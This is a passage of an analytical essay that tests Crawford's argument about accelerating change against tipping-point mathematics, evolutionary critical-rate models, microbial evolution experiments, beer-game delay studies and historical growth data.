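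They also give an example with an exact answer. Let y be the system's position relative to a target that moves at speed r. Then

y' = y² − μ + r,

where μ is a positive constant. With μ = 1 and no movement, the system rests at y = −1. At r = 0.75 it settles at −0.5, and at r = 0.99 it settles at −0.1, so it lags further behind but still follows. At r = 1.01 the right-hand side is positive everywhere. The system then has no place to settle, and y grows without limit. The critical rate is exactly μ.

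At r = 1.01, just above the critical rate, the system takes about 30 units of time to break away, although it normally recovers from most of a small disturbance in half a unit. For most of those 30 units, the system would appear to be keeping up.

Crawford's claim that a system has a critical rate is therefore true of some systems, even without an accident or outside shock, but not of all. If the magnet's pull grew stronger with distance, as a spring's does, the clip would trail further behind at higher speeds but would always follow.

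The model also shows what the two main objections to Crawford's argument, adaptive speed-up and bounded change, would require. Adaptive speed-up raises the critical rate in proportion, since a system that recovers twice as fast can follow a target that moves twice as fast. Bounded change can prevent tipping at any speed. In the simple model with one variable, a target can't cause tipping if it moves less than the tipping radius in total, because the system can never be further behind than the target has moved. Tipping also need not be permanent. In another of Ashwin and colleagues' examples, the system has only one stable state, so it eventually returns there if conditions stop changing.

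Researchers have since found the effect in many models. The works cited in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (2026) include studies of tropical cyclones, "zombie fires" and the link between the Greenland ice sheet and the circulation of the Atlantic. Larger models give more complicated results. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) points out that earlier studies found critical rates for particular starting conditions in systems with few variables. When a system behaves chaotically, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a spread of tipping probabilities describes it better than a single threshold. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) shows that the boundary between tipping and following can be a fractal. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in the rate may switch the outcome,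 and another tiny change may switch it back. So even if a civilization has something like a critical rate, there may be no single value below which it is safe.

### Evolution towards a moving optimum

Evolutionary biologists have worked out the theory of critical rates in the most detail. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the basic model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews both. In the basic model, a population has a trait, such as body size, and the environment favours a particular value of it. This optimum moves by an amount k every generation.

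The result takes four steps, where L is the distance by which the population's average lags behind the optimum:

1. The further behind the population is, the more slowly it grows. Its growth rate per generation is r_max − γL²/2, where r_max is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population and γ is the strength of selection.
2. Selection moves the average towards the optimum by GγL per generation, where G is the heritable variation in the trait. A population that is further behind therefore evolves faster.
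3. The lag stops growing when the population moves as fast as the optimum, so that GγL = k. This gives a constant lag of L = k/(Gγ).
4. The population can only last if its growth rate at that lag isn't negative. Setting the growth rate to zero gives the critical rate, k_crit = G√(2γ r_max).

In this example, the trait is measured in standard deviations, so one unit is a typical difference between individuals. G is 0.4, γ is 0.04, and r_max is 0.5, so a perfectly adapted population grows by about 65% a generation. The critical rate is then 0.08 standard deviations a generation.

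| Speed of the optimum (standard deviations a generation) | Final lag (standard deviations) | Change in numbers each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | grows by about 45% |
| 0.08 | 5 | none |
| 0.10 | 6.25 | shrinks by about 25% |

At the highest speed in the table, the population will eventually die out, but someone counting its members would see no decline for about 100 generations. The lag takes that long to pass five standard deviations, the point where numbers begin to fall.

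The final lag in the example also equals the distance the optimum moves in about 62 generations, whatever its speed. The population is like a fixed-lag society, adapted to the world of about 62 generations ago. It can still die out, because survival depends on the absolute gap, not the ratio. We can't determine from the evolutionary model whether the harm from outdated institutions works the same way. If it does, with a fixed limit on how large a gap a society can withstand, exponential growth is enough for Crawford's conclusion.

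Bürger and Lynch estimated that populations can sustain change of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation a generation, and thought the limit could be as low as a hundredth. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, tested this on 119,984 simulated populations of 1,000 individuals each, drawing most of their characteristics from surveys of natural populations. Only 5.1% of the populations kept up with their environment for the full 240,000 generations, and half were extinct after 141. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain no more than 2–4% of a standard deviation a generation. Even that may be too high for some species, because the simulation restored each population to full size every generation as long as any individuals survived.

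(Survival is never certain below the critical rate either. As *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) notes, any finite population will eventually die out by chance. Above the critical rate it happens much sooner.)

Individuals can also adjust within their own lifetimes, which biologists call plasticity. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) added this to the model in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*. If individuals make up for half of the environmental change, evolution only has to cover the other half, and the critical rate doubles as long as plasticity doesn't reduce fitness in other ways. But plasticity only helps if the cues are reliable. Kopp and Matuszewski report that strong responses to unreliable cues raise the risk of extinction, just as a wrong forecast leaves the bather with an error.

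Great tits in one Dutch population have to time their egg-laying to match the spring peak in caterpillars. They lay earlier in warm springs, but not early enough to match the peak. Researchers who applied Bürger and Lynch's model to these birds found that even mild climate change would shift the best laying date almost as fast as the population could sustain.

This theory is good support for Crawford's story of two species that both die out when conditions change fast enough. But its critical rate depends on genetic variation and reproduction, and societies adapt mostly by other means. They can copy a solution from another country within a year, and the people who lack it don't have to die for it to spread. The theory therefore makes a critical rate for societies plausible, but it doesn't establish how high that rate would be or whether it would stay constant.

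### A model in which slowness helps

Bena, Droz and colleagues (2008) found in *How bad is to be slow-reacting* that whether a population of fast reactors survives change better than a population of slow ones depends on how much offspring differ from their parents. They simulated individuals on a 100-by-100 grid, in an environment whose optimum either oscillated or jumped once. Each individual reacted with its own delay, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.

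Longer delays raised the risk of extinction when mutations were large. They lowered it when mutations were small, except when the environment oscillated very fast. In one comparison with small mutations, the optimum jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The population with delays of up to 1,000 time steps survived, while an otherwise identical one with delays of up to 50 died out.

The population benefited because its individuals reacted at different times. Some were always well suited to conditions, and they kept the population going while their descendants slowly adapted. Bena and colleagues note that an equal delay for everybody would only shift the same events in time. A society may benefit similarly if some regions keep older methods for a while, since it doesn't rely entirely on one response.

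But "delay" has an unusual meaning in this model. An individual's risk of dying depends on how well it suits the environment as it was some time ago, so an individual that reacts slowly is also harmed later. In the frying-pan example, the equivalent would be curtains that take longer to catch fire. The window for responding grows at least as much as the delay does. The result is a good reason not to assume that faster is always safer, but it doesn't show that responding late to harm already under way does any good.

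### Models of institutions

Few models try to describe institutions directly. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, by the independent researcher Taeyoon Kim, does so with two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, one for the spread of generative AI and the other for the share of it that rules cover. Kim defines the total burden on society as the area between the curves while the technology is ahead.

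Kim takes the dates for the rules from the European Union's AI Act. The wait is the 1.67 years from the launch of ChatGPT to the law's entry into force, and the rollout is the two further years the law originally allowed before most of it applied. Starting a year earlier cuts the total burden by 64%, while shortening the rollout by a year cuts it by only 30%. Kim concludes that governments should start early with rough guidelines instead of taking longer to write a perfect law.

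The advantage of an early start is mostly built into the equations. The curve for the rules reaches its midpoint after the wait plus half the rollout, so shortening the wait by a year moves the midpoint a full year earlier, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it six months earlier. The model also leaves out the harm bad rules can do. A guideline written before anyone understands the technology counts for as much as a good law, so starting earlier can never do harm in this model, whereas acting on a bad forecast did harm in the shower example.

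Because both curves level off at 1, the total burden is finite. In Kim's base case, it equals about a year and a half of full use of the technology with no rules. Technological change is bounded in this model, and the rules always catch up. Crawford could reply that another technology will follow this one. If a similar technology arrived every year, the burden would stay constant, at about one and a half technologies' worth of missing rules. It would grow without limit only if new technologies arrived at ever shorter intervals while the rules took as long as before.

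The numbers in models like this rest on very little data. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (Cattani, 2026) goes further than Kim and describes a whole civilization by its complexity, "informational entropy", pressure, resilience and legitimacy, each of which acts on the others after a delay. In this model, delays can turn a stable balance into an unstable one. But nobody has a unit for legitimacy, and Cattani says that the threshold for instability depends on how one chooses to scale the variables. Biologists know what to measure, but they also lack data. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, which applies Bürger and Lynch's model to wild animals, reports that some of the necessary figures were unavailable.

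Kim's model uses real dates, but they all come from a single law. The steepness of its technology curve is based on how fast the computing power used to train AI systems was doubling, not on how fast people adopt the systems. Kim offers no data for the assumption that the technology reaches its midpoint after exactly one year, and acknowledges that the percentages illustrate a tendency and aren't predictions. The percentages depend heavily on that assumption. If the midpoint comes after two years instead of one, the same calculation gives cuts of about 95% and 40%.

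## Experiments with microbes and with people

The evolutionary models treat a population's ability to adapt as fixed, so fast enough change always exceeds it. Crawford needs a similar assumption to hold outside the models, and he supports it with the argument in Erasmatazz's *Capacity for Change* that competition eliminates spare adaptability. He gives the example of Joe, a restaurant owner who adds several oat-free dishes to his menu because his cousin can't eat oats. Hardly anyone orders them, but Joe still has to pay for the ingredients and extra training, and he goes out of business. Similarly, a species that could raise its mutation rate in an emergency would be outcompeted because maintaining that rarely used ability takes resources.

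(His example of the two species contains a slip. He says the slower one can handle slow change, and then has it die out in an environment that changes slowly. Presumably he means that it can handle only very slow change.)

Human culture, which the same essay also discusses, is a large counterexample. Crawford writes that genes need tens of thousands of generations to adapt to a major change in the environment, while culture needs only a handful. So at least one species has become thousands of times faster at adapting, and natural selection produced the brains that made this possible without foresight. Crawford can reply that culture raised the critical rate once and has its own limit, which he puts at roughly a century per major change. But the cost argument gives no reason to think that this was the last such increase.

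### Raising the dose

McGrath (2022), in *Highlight*, traces controlled evolution experiments back to William Dallinger in the late 19th century. Dallinger slowly warmed microbes over about seven years, until they lived at 70°C, a temperature that would have killed their ancestors.

Haley Lindsey, Jenna Gallie, Susan Taylor and Ben Kerr published the best-known modern experiment on the speed of change in *Nature* in 2013. They grew 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly transferred each one to fresh liquid. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, every population began without any antibiotic and ended at the same maximum dose of rifampicin. One group got the full dose right after its first transfer, another reached it halfway through, and a third only at the end. In an early account, Gallie reported that fewer populations survived when the dose rose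 faster.

The group with the sudden increase also spent the longest time at the full dose, so exposure time may explain part of the difference. The genetic results suggest that speed mattered too. University of Washington's *mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) reports that many survivors of the slower increases had several protective mutations. The researchers tested each mutation on its own and found that some helped only at low doses. These mutations couldn't save a population at the full dose, but they led to a second mutation that could. Bacteria that went straight into the full dose got no benefit from the first mutation, so they couldn't reach the second.

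Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance*, came closer to Crawford's exponential curve. They raised the dose of an antibiotic by 25%, 50% or 100% every day, regardless of how the bacteria responded. They tested three drugs, with eight lineages of *E. coli* for each combination of drug and schedule. In a separate setup, the dose depended on the bacteria's growth. Every day the researchers exposed four lineages per drug to a range of doses, each twice the one before, and continued each lineage with cells from the highest dose at which any grew.

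After 14 days, the bacteria that set their own pace tolerated far more of each drug than bacteria that had never been exposed to it. The last column gives the constant daily increase that would have produced the same result.

| Drug | Tolerance after 14 days | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|
| Amikacin | 170 times normal | about 44% |
| Piperacillin | 80 times normal | about 37% |
| Tetracycline | 15 times normal | about 21% |

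Lineages on the fixed schedules died out when the dose passed what the self-paced lineages could tolerate. The dose that doubled daily reached the level that stops ordinary *E. coli* on day 4, so by day 14 it would have been about a thousand times that level, beyond anything in the table. A dose rising by 25% a day would have been only about nine times that level. Tolerance can multiply too, so exponential growth defeats a population only when the population's tolerance multiplies more slowly. The bacteria evolved this tolerance in about 60 generations, far fewer than the tens of thousands Crawford allows, although tolerating one drug is a smaller change than the ones he has in mind.

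Two weeks is too short to show that tolerance could keep multiplying, and none of these schedules accelerated in the stronger sense, in which the percentage increase itself rises. The experiment does show how much it helps to delay each change until the population is ready. *Investigating the consequences of the mating system for drug resistance evolution in Caenorhabditis elegans* simulates the same kind of arrangement in *C. elegans*, a small worm that biologists often use in drug experiments. The dose rises only when the average worm is laying at least 20 eggs. All the simulated populations on this schedule survived, while most of those that went straight into a high dose died out within 20 generations.

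Change can come in steps that are too large, even when each step comes only after a population has adjusted to the last. In *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa*, Melero‐Jiménez, Martín‐Clemente and colleagues (2020) moved cultures of a freshwater microbe to saltier water only once they were growing as well as cultures without salt. Near the lethal level, each step tripled the salt for some cultures and raised it by half for others. In the two strains that originally died at 7 grams of salt per litre, 20 of 24 cultures got past that level with small steps and 13 of 24 with large ones. The highest salinity that any culture survived was 13.6 grams with small steps and 8.1 with large ones. This second comparison is less fair, because the next large step after 8.1 grams was 24.3, so cultures given large steps were never tested at 13.6.

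Survival also depends on factors other than pace. In *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics in the model pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, bacteria that were already resistant to one drug had to adapt to another. When they faced only the new drug, they died out more often under strong increases in dose than under mild ones. But the choice of drugs seems to have mattered more. About half the populations died out with one pair of drugs and about a tenth with another. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) found in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* that a population's size and initial genetic diversity both influenced whether it persisted. So a critical rate applies to a particular population facing a particular threat, and it's misleading to speak of a single critical rate for a species, let alone for a civilization.

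Fast change can also leave the survivors worse off. Collins and de Meaux, in *Adaptation to different rates of environmental change in Chlamydomonas*, followed single-celled algae for over 200 generations and found that populations ended up growing faster if their environment had changed slowly. Jahn and colleagues found that mild selection produced bacteria that grew better than the self-paced ones, whatever their level of resistance. But the same key resistance mutations appeared at every pace, so fast change doesn't always close off evolutionary routes the way it did with rifampicin.

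There is some evidence that the pattern holds on a much larger scale. In *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, Rothman and Petrovskii point out that the idea that environmental change can outpace adaptation has lacked support at the scale of the whole planet. They assume that species differ in how fast they can adapt and that those which adapt too slowly go extinct. This predicts that as the environment changes faster, extinctions follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. They report that extinctions in the fossil record follow such a curve when plotted against changes in the global carbon cycle. If civilizations also differ in how fast they can adapt, the same reasoning predicts that a given pace of change would destroy some and spare others, whereas Crawford's argument requires every civilization to reach a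 pace it can't survive.

### Whether adaptability can evolve

Bacteria can't foresee anything, so they provide a fair test of Crawford's claim that an adjustable ability to change wouldn't evolve. Until recently, there was little experimental evidence on whether natural selection favours *evolvability*, the ability to produce useful variation that offspring inherit (Wagner, 2022).

Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), ran a three-year experiment with four groups of eight lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can live in two forms. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, while the other makes none and moves into the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The researchers started each vial from a single colony of one form and gave it three or six days to produce the other by a new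 mutation. If it did, the lineage went on to the next vial, where it had to switch back. If it didn't, the lineage was extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

One group died out completely at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost genes for repairing DNA, which raised their mutation rates about 300-fold and 350-fold across the whole genome. In the last group, a stretch of seven DNA letters near the start of one gene began to repeat. When a cell copies repeated DNA, it easily adds or drops a repeat by mistake, and in this gene such mistakes change the cell from one form to the other. The mutation rate at this one spot rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate elsewhere stayed the same. Before lineages began changing form in this way, 26% of them went extinct at each switch, compared with 10% afterwards.

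Each of the mutations that led to this hypermutable gene was useful at once, because it produced the form that the cell needed at the time. Some of them also happened to make later switches easier, and the lineages that carried those mutations outlived the rest. The ability to adapt was therefore a side effect of mutations that were already useful, which avoids Crawford's objection that an ability with no present use is a burden.

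Barnett and colleagues then made the environment change faster. They founded 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy of the seven letters, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages managed the first switch by dropping the extra copy. This repaired the gene but left them unable to switch back in time, and all of them were extinct a day later. The lineages that lasted descended from cells that had added three copies instead. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16, so they had evolved to adapt faster without any foresight.

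Other results support Crawford's point about cost. While the pace was slower, every lineage that had gained extra copies eventually went back to one, partly because a large population didn't need such an extreme mutation rate. Something similar happened in the long-running *E. coli* experiment that Crawford himself mentions. As *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* recounts, six of its twelve populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and most of the fast-mutating lineages later evolved lower rates again. Selection does seem to trim adaptability that a population no longer needs. But it can also bring it back, and an ability that rises and falls with need is close to the one Crawford called implausible. (Many bacteria also raise their mutation rate when something damages their DNA, though biologists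 disagree about whether selection favoured this for the sake of adaptation or whether it is a by-product of emergency repair.)

The experiment still falls well short of refuting Crawford's conclusion. The bacteria only had to switch between the same two forms, so past challenges were a good guide to future ones. Barnett and colleagues call their setup "contrived" and expect evolvability to evolve where challenges repeat, but Crawford worries about a pace of change that has never occurred. The researchers also increased the pace only once. Even these bacteria have a minimum delay, because a cell can't pass on a new mutation faster than it divides.

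Some evidence suggests that adaptability can carry over to new problems. When lineages switched forms through the repeated letters, 21% of them picked up additional mutations, compared with 6% of lineages that switched in other ways, and some of those mutations were beneficial. Barnett and colleagues suggest that early switching gave the cells a head start on other problems. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour, a demand no earlier generation had faced. Strong selection had made the proteins fold more reliably, so they could tolerate more mutations and evolved the new colour sooner. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in the long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the most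 potential for further adaptation.

The more serious problem for a civilization is that the bacteria became adaptable only because some lineages died and survivors replaced them. Without replacement, all four groups would have died out early. If a planet has only one civilization, no other can replace it. Selection could work among companies, cities or countries within a civilization, but only if the failure of one doesn't bring down the others.

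### People managing delays

Unlike bacteria, people can work out that a delay exists and allow for it. The bather in the shower could cancel the effect of the delay by remembering the corrections that hadn't yet reached the shower head, but in experiments people are surprisingly bad at allowing for delays in this way.

John Sterman, a management scientist at MIT, reported the classic results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). In the beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and the players aren't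 allowed to talk. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

Sterman analyzed 11 games with 44 players. The average team's costs were about $2,000, compared with about $200 under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Orders grew as they moved up the chain, and an increase of four cases a week in the shop led to an average peak increase of 28 at the factory. When the beer arrived, stocks piled up and orders collapsed. Many players blamed wild swings in customer demand, but demand had changed only once.

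Suppose a player is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra cases every week until the shelf fills up. By the time the first 12 arrive four weeks later, the player has ordered 48. Sterman estimated that players, on average, gave beer already on order about a third of the weight they should have. They could have written these orders down and had all the information needed to compensate for the delay, but they mostly didn't use it.

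The result is relevant to Crawford's argument because the game involves no acceleration. A single modest change, followed by complete stability, was enough to make late corrections ten times as expensive as necessary. The supply chain didn't collapse, though, and customers eventually got their beer.

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Rachel Croson, Karen Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman kept customer demand constant and told every player so, but orders still swung, partly because players couldn't be sure what the others would do. Giving everyone some extra stock at the start made the swings smaller. This is a problem for the story of Joe's restaurant, because the extra stock is the kind of idle capacity that Crawford expects competition to remove, and the teams that had it did better. In *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Diana Wu and Katok found that training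 improved players' understanding of the game, but it improved the team's results only if the players could also talk to each other and agree on a strategy.

Longer delays hurt performance even when people work alone. Ernst Diehl and Sterman, in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), had individuals manage the inventory of a simulated company. They varied how long decisions took to have an effect and how strongly those decisions fed back into sales. As delays and feedback grew, people fell further behind the best possible performance. In the harder versions, many did worse than a rule that left the system alone. This fits the mathematics of the shower, in which a strong correction based on old information does more harm than a gentle one.

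Leaving a fire alone is a bad strategy because fire spreads along its whole edge, so the area it destroys grows faster the longer it burns. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer asked people to play a fire chief who sends units to fires in a simulated forest. People lost more forest when reports from the units arrived late. They could have compensated by sending more units than the latest report seemed to call for, or by letting the units act on what they could see for themselves, but Brehmer found that they made little use of either. Real fire services train for both, which suggests that an organization can learn to handle a delay that an untrained individual handles badly.

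That is one reason to be careful about applying these results to a civilization. The participants were mostly students, they had an hour or two to learn, and little was at stake if they failed. The tasks were also far simpler than anything a government faces, with one or two quantities to control and rules that never changed, so even these poor results may overstate how well people would do in government. But the rules also prevented participants from shortening the delay or slowing the threat, which are the remedies that matter most to Crawford's argument. A player in the beer game can't buy faster trucks, telephone the shop or persuade customers to wait. Brehmer's fire chiefs couldn't clear the undergrowth or ban campfires.

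## Historical data on the pace of technological change

Researchers controlled how fast conditions changed in those experiments, but nobody controls the pace of technology as a whole, so evidence about it has to come from history. Crawford says progress always accelerates, but growth has to be faster than exponential for every window for responding to shrink.

### Lists of inventions

Erasmatazz's main essay supports the premise with short histories of individual products. Crawford's list of writing tools begins with the reed stylus of 3000 BCE and ends with the gel pen of 1980, and the gaps between entries shrink from 2,300 years to about ten. He says that telephones hardly changed for nearly a century and that most of the big changes came in the last twenty years.

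The latest entries on his lists suggest a slowdown. He names no new pen for the 45 years between 1980 and his essay. In his list of lights, the intervals after the kerosene lamp lengthen from 30 to 40 to 60 years. He calculates that the power of his Macs rose by a factor of ten quintillion, but he gets that number by multiplying together clock speed, memory, storage and display memory. By this formula, a machine that is twice as good in all four respects is sixteen times as powerful. The total is equivalent to each of the four growing by a factor of about 56,000, which is still enormous.

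Lists like these also have a selection problem. Crawford gives felt-tip, rollerball and gel pens an entry each, but covers every kind of reed pen used over 1,300 years in a single entry. Suppose people invent ten notable tools every century and forget half of the older ones with each century that passes. A list made today would have ten tools from the last century, five from the century before and two or three from the one before that. The rate of invention would seem to double every century, even though it never changed.

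Researchers have even more freedom when choosing larger milestones. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits François Meyer with perhaps the first "law of acceleration" for human history. In 1947 Meyer based this law on four upswings, which he dated to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each interval is about 40% as long as the one before. But six thousand years of history contain so many events that anyone can find four that fit such a pattern.

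### When single technologies level off

A technology follows an *S-curve* when it improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Crawford accepts that single products level off in this way, through what he calls a "perception of adequacy", but he argues that new kinds of product keep starting new S-curves, so the total can go on growing.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish acceleration. Suppose a new technology takes off every twenty years. If each adds as much as the one before, the total grows linearly, and if each adds twice as much, the total grows exponentially, doubling every twenty years. Growth is faster than exponential only if new technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals or the factor by which each contribution exceeds the last keeps rising.

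Roodman describes a version of this idea by the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve is too small to notice until it overtakes the slower ones, and the takeovers correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson suggested that in the next phase the economy would double within days. Three takeovers are few data points for such a bold projection, and Meyer's four dates have much the same weakness.

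### Population and output

Researchers have mostly used population to measure overall technological change. Counting people requires less judgment than counting inventions, although the ancient figures are very rough. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compiles estimates going back a million years. The table gives a few of them, with the population's doubling time at each growth rate.

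| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| 1–200 CE | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1700–1750 | 610 million | 0.33% | 209 years |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Until the 1960s this is much faster than exponential growth, and Kremer has a simple explanation for it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. Better technology then feeds more people, until income per head is back at the level where the population stops growing. The result is

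p'/p = gp/(1 − α),

where p is the population, g is the inventiveness of each person and α describes how strongly output depends on labour. The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Kremer also checked the idea against societies that had no contact with each other's technology. Those that started with more people advanced faster.

This is the best evidence that technological progress speeds up further progress, but even here the claim that it always does is too strong. In Kremer's figures, the population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE and didn't grow that fast again until after 1000 CE. A civilization could adapt a great deal during a pause of some 1,200 years.

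The larger break in population growth came in the twentieth century. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the gap between the predicted and actual population has been clear since the late 1970s. Complexity Science Hub is due to hold its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna as the date arrives, to discuss the sense and nonsense of such predictions.

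In Kremer's fuller model, the break happens because once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children as they get richer, so better technology no longer produces more inventors. Yakovenko suggests that the long-run pattern has a different weakness, because growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. In his fit, the population before then grew exponentially, multiplying by e every 2,080 years. He attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels, and if he is right, the sharpest acceleration had a cause that a civilization can use only once.

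Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled economic output since 10,000 BCE. His model includes random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that can affect all later growth. He estimates that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Most of the historical record falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. When he adds estimates going back a million years, the median date becomes 2060 with yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 with one figure per decade. If his main series stops in 2000, the median date is 2031, or 2022 with another economist's estimates of world output.

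Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, though he doesn't expect infinite output. The ancient figures are partly guesswork, since he assumes an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BCE and fills many later gaps by assuming that incomes rose with population. But when he multiplies or divides the oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the projected date moves by only three or four years.

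The recent figures are more of a problem for Crawford. From 1960 on, each observation falls lower in the model's predicted range than the last, so growth has repeatedly failed to speed up as much as the earlier record implied. In the United States, output per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman points out that standard theory has no good explanation for such steadiness, and he thinks it could be a temporary interruption, which it must be for Crawford's premise to hold.

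Roodman's model also bears on the claim about every civilization. When he includes data from a million years ago and starts the simulation there, the economy has only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, and output dwindles in almost all the simulated histories. He warns that the model is surely incomplete, and a version that starts in 10,000 BCE makes a takeoff nearly certain. Still, a feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to cause a takeoff.

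### Productivity and research

Output can grow without new ideas if people work more or build more machines. Economists therefore usually use *total factor productivity*, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for, as a proxy for technology. Most of their models assume that it grows exponentially.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that productivity grows linearly, by a constant amount each year, rather than exponentially, by a constant percentage. Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. After forty years it had roughly doubled, so the same yearly increase was only about 1.2% of the new level. Both models fit the data from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, but when used to forecast 1984 to 2019, the linear model is far more accurate, while the exponential model predicts too much growth. In data for 23 countries since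 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

This finding is close to the opposite of Crawford's first premise. NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* summarizes it as new ideas adding to knowledge rather than multiplying it. Under linear growth, if a society lags by a fixed number of years, the gap shrinks in relative terms. On Philippon's trend line, American productivity in 1987 was 1.98 times its level forty years earlier. By 2019, this forty-year ratio had fallen to about 1.55.

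The line does bend, however. Using British income per head for the years before 1890, Philippon finds that the yearly step became larger in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. He connects these changes to new technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity. Growth has therefore accelerated in three jumps over four centuries, with long straight stretches in between. Another jump could come at any time, and it could not be predicted from the data for the earlier stretches.

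Other economists have looked at how much effort progress takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each achieves. Engineers have doubled the density of computer chips about every two years for half a century, but the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their overall estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this and complementary evidence and concludes that innovation mostly gets harder.

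Philippon cites an objection by Guzey and colleagues, who showed that the result depends on how one measures productivity. If progress is naturally linear, a falling percentage growth rate doesn't mean that progress is slowing. This objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because if the number of researchers rises while the yearly gain stays the same, each researcher still adds less.

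Falling productivity per researcher doesn't rule out acceleration either. Roodman notes that growth can speed up while research gets harder, if research effort grows fast enough. He also sees no clear trend towards harder discoveries over the very long run. But it is difficult to keep research effort growing. If one worker in 200 does research and the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, every worker is a researcher in about a century. After that, further doubling has to come from a growing population or from machines that do research.

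### What the series measure

Crawford writes that the years from 2000 to 2025 brought more technological change than the whole twentieth century. Data on world output support this claim. Roodman reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it increased by a larger amount in those 19 years than in the previous hundred. But American productivity data contradict the claim, since on Philippon's trend line productivity rose almost three times as much between 1947 and 2000 as between 2000 and 2019.

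The two measures disagree partly because much of the world's recent growth came from diffusion, as poorer countries adopted existing technologies. Lists of milestones and studies of research effort track invention, whereas world output combines invention, diffusion and population growth. None of these series measures social disruption, which is what Crawford mostly means by change. Productivity can rise without disruption, for example through a better fertilizer. An engineered virus could disrupt everyone's lives without raising productivity, so Philippon's straight line is less reassuring than it looks.

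Response windows often depend more on diffusion than on invention, because many harms grow with the number of users. A phone that damages children's sleep does little harm while only a thousand people own one. The historical record on diffusion favours Crawford. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates that countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, based on data for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It also finds that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It finds an average lag of 41 years and also that lags have declined.

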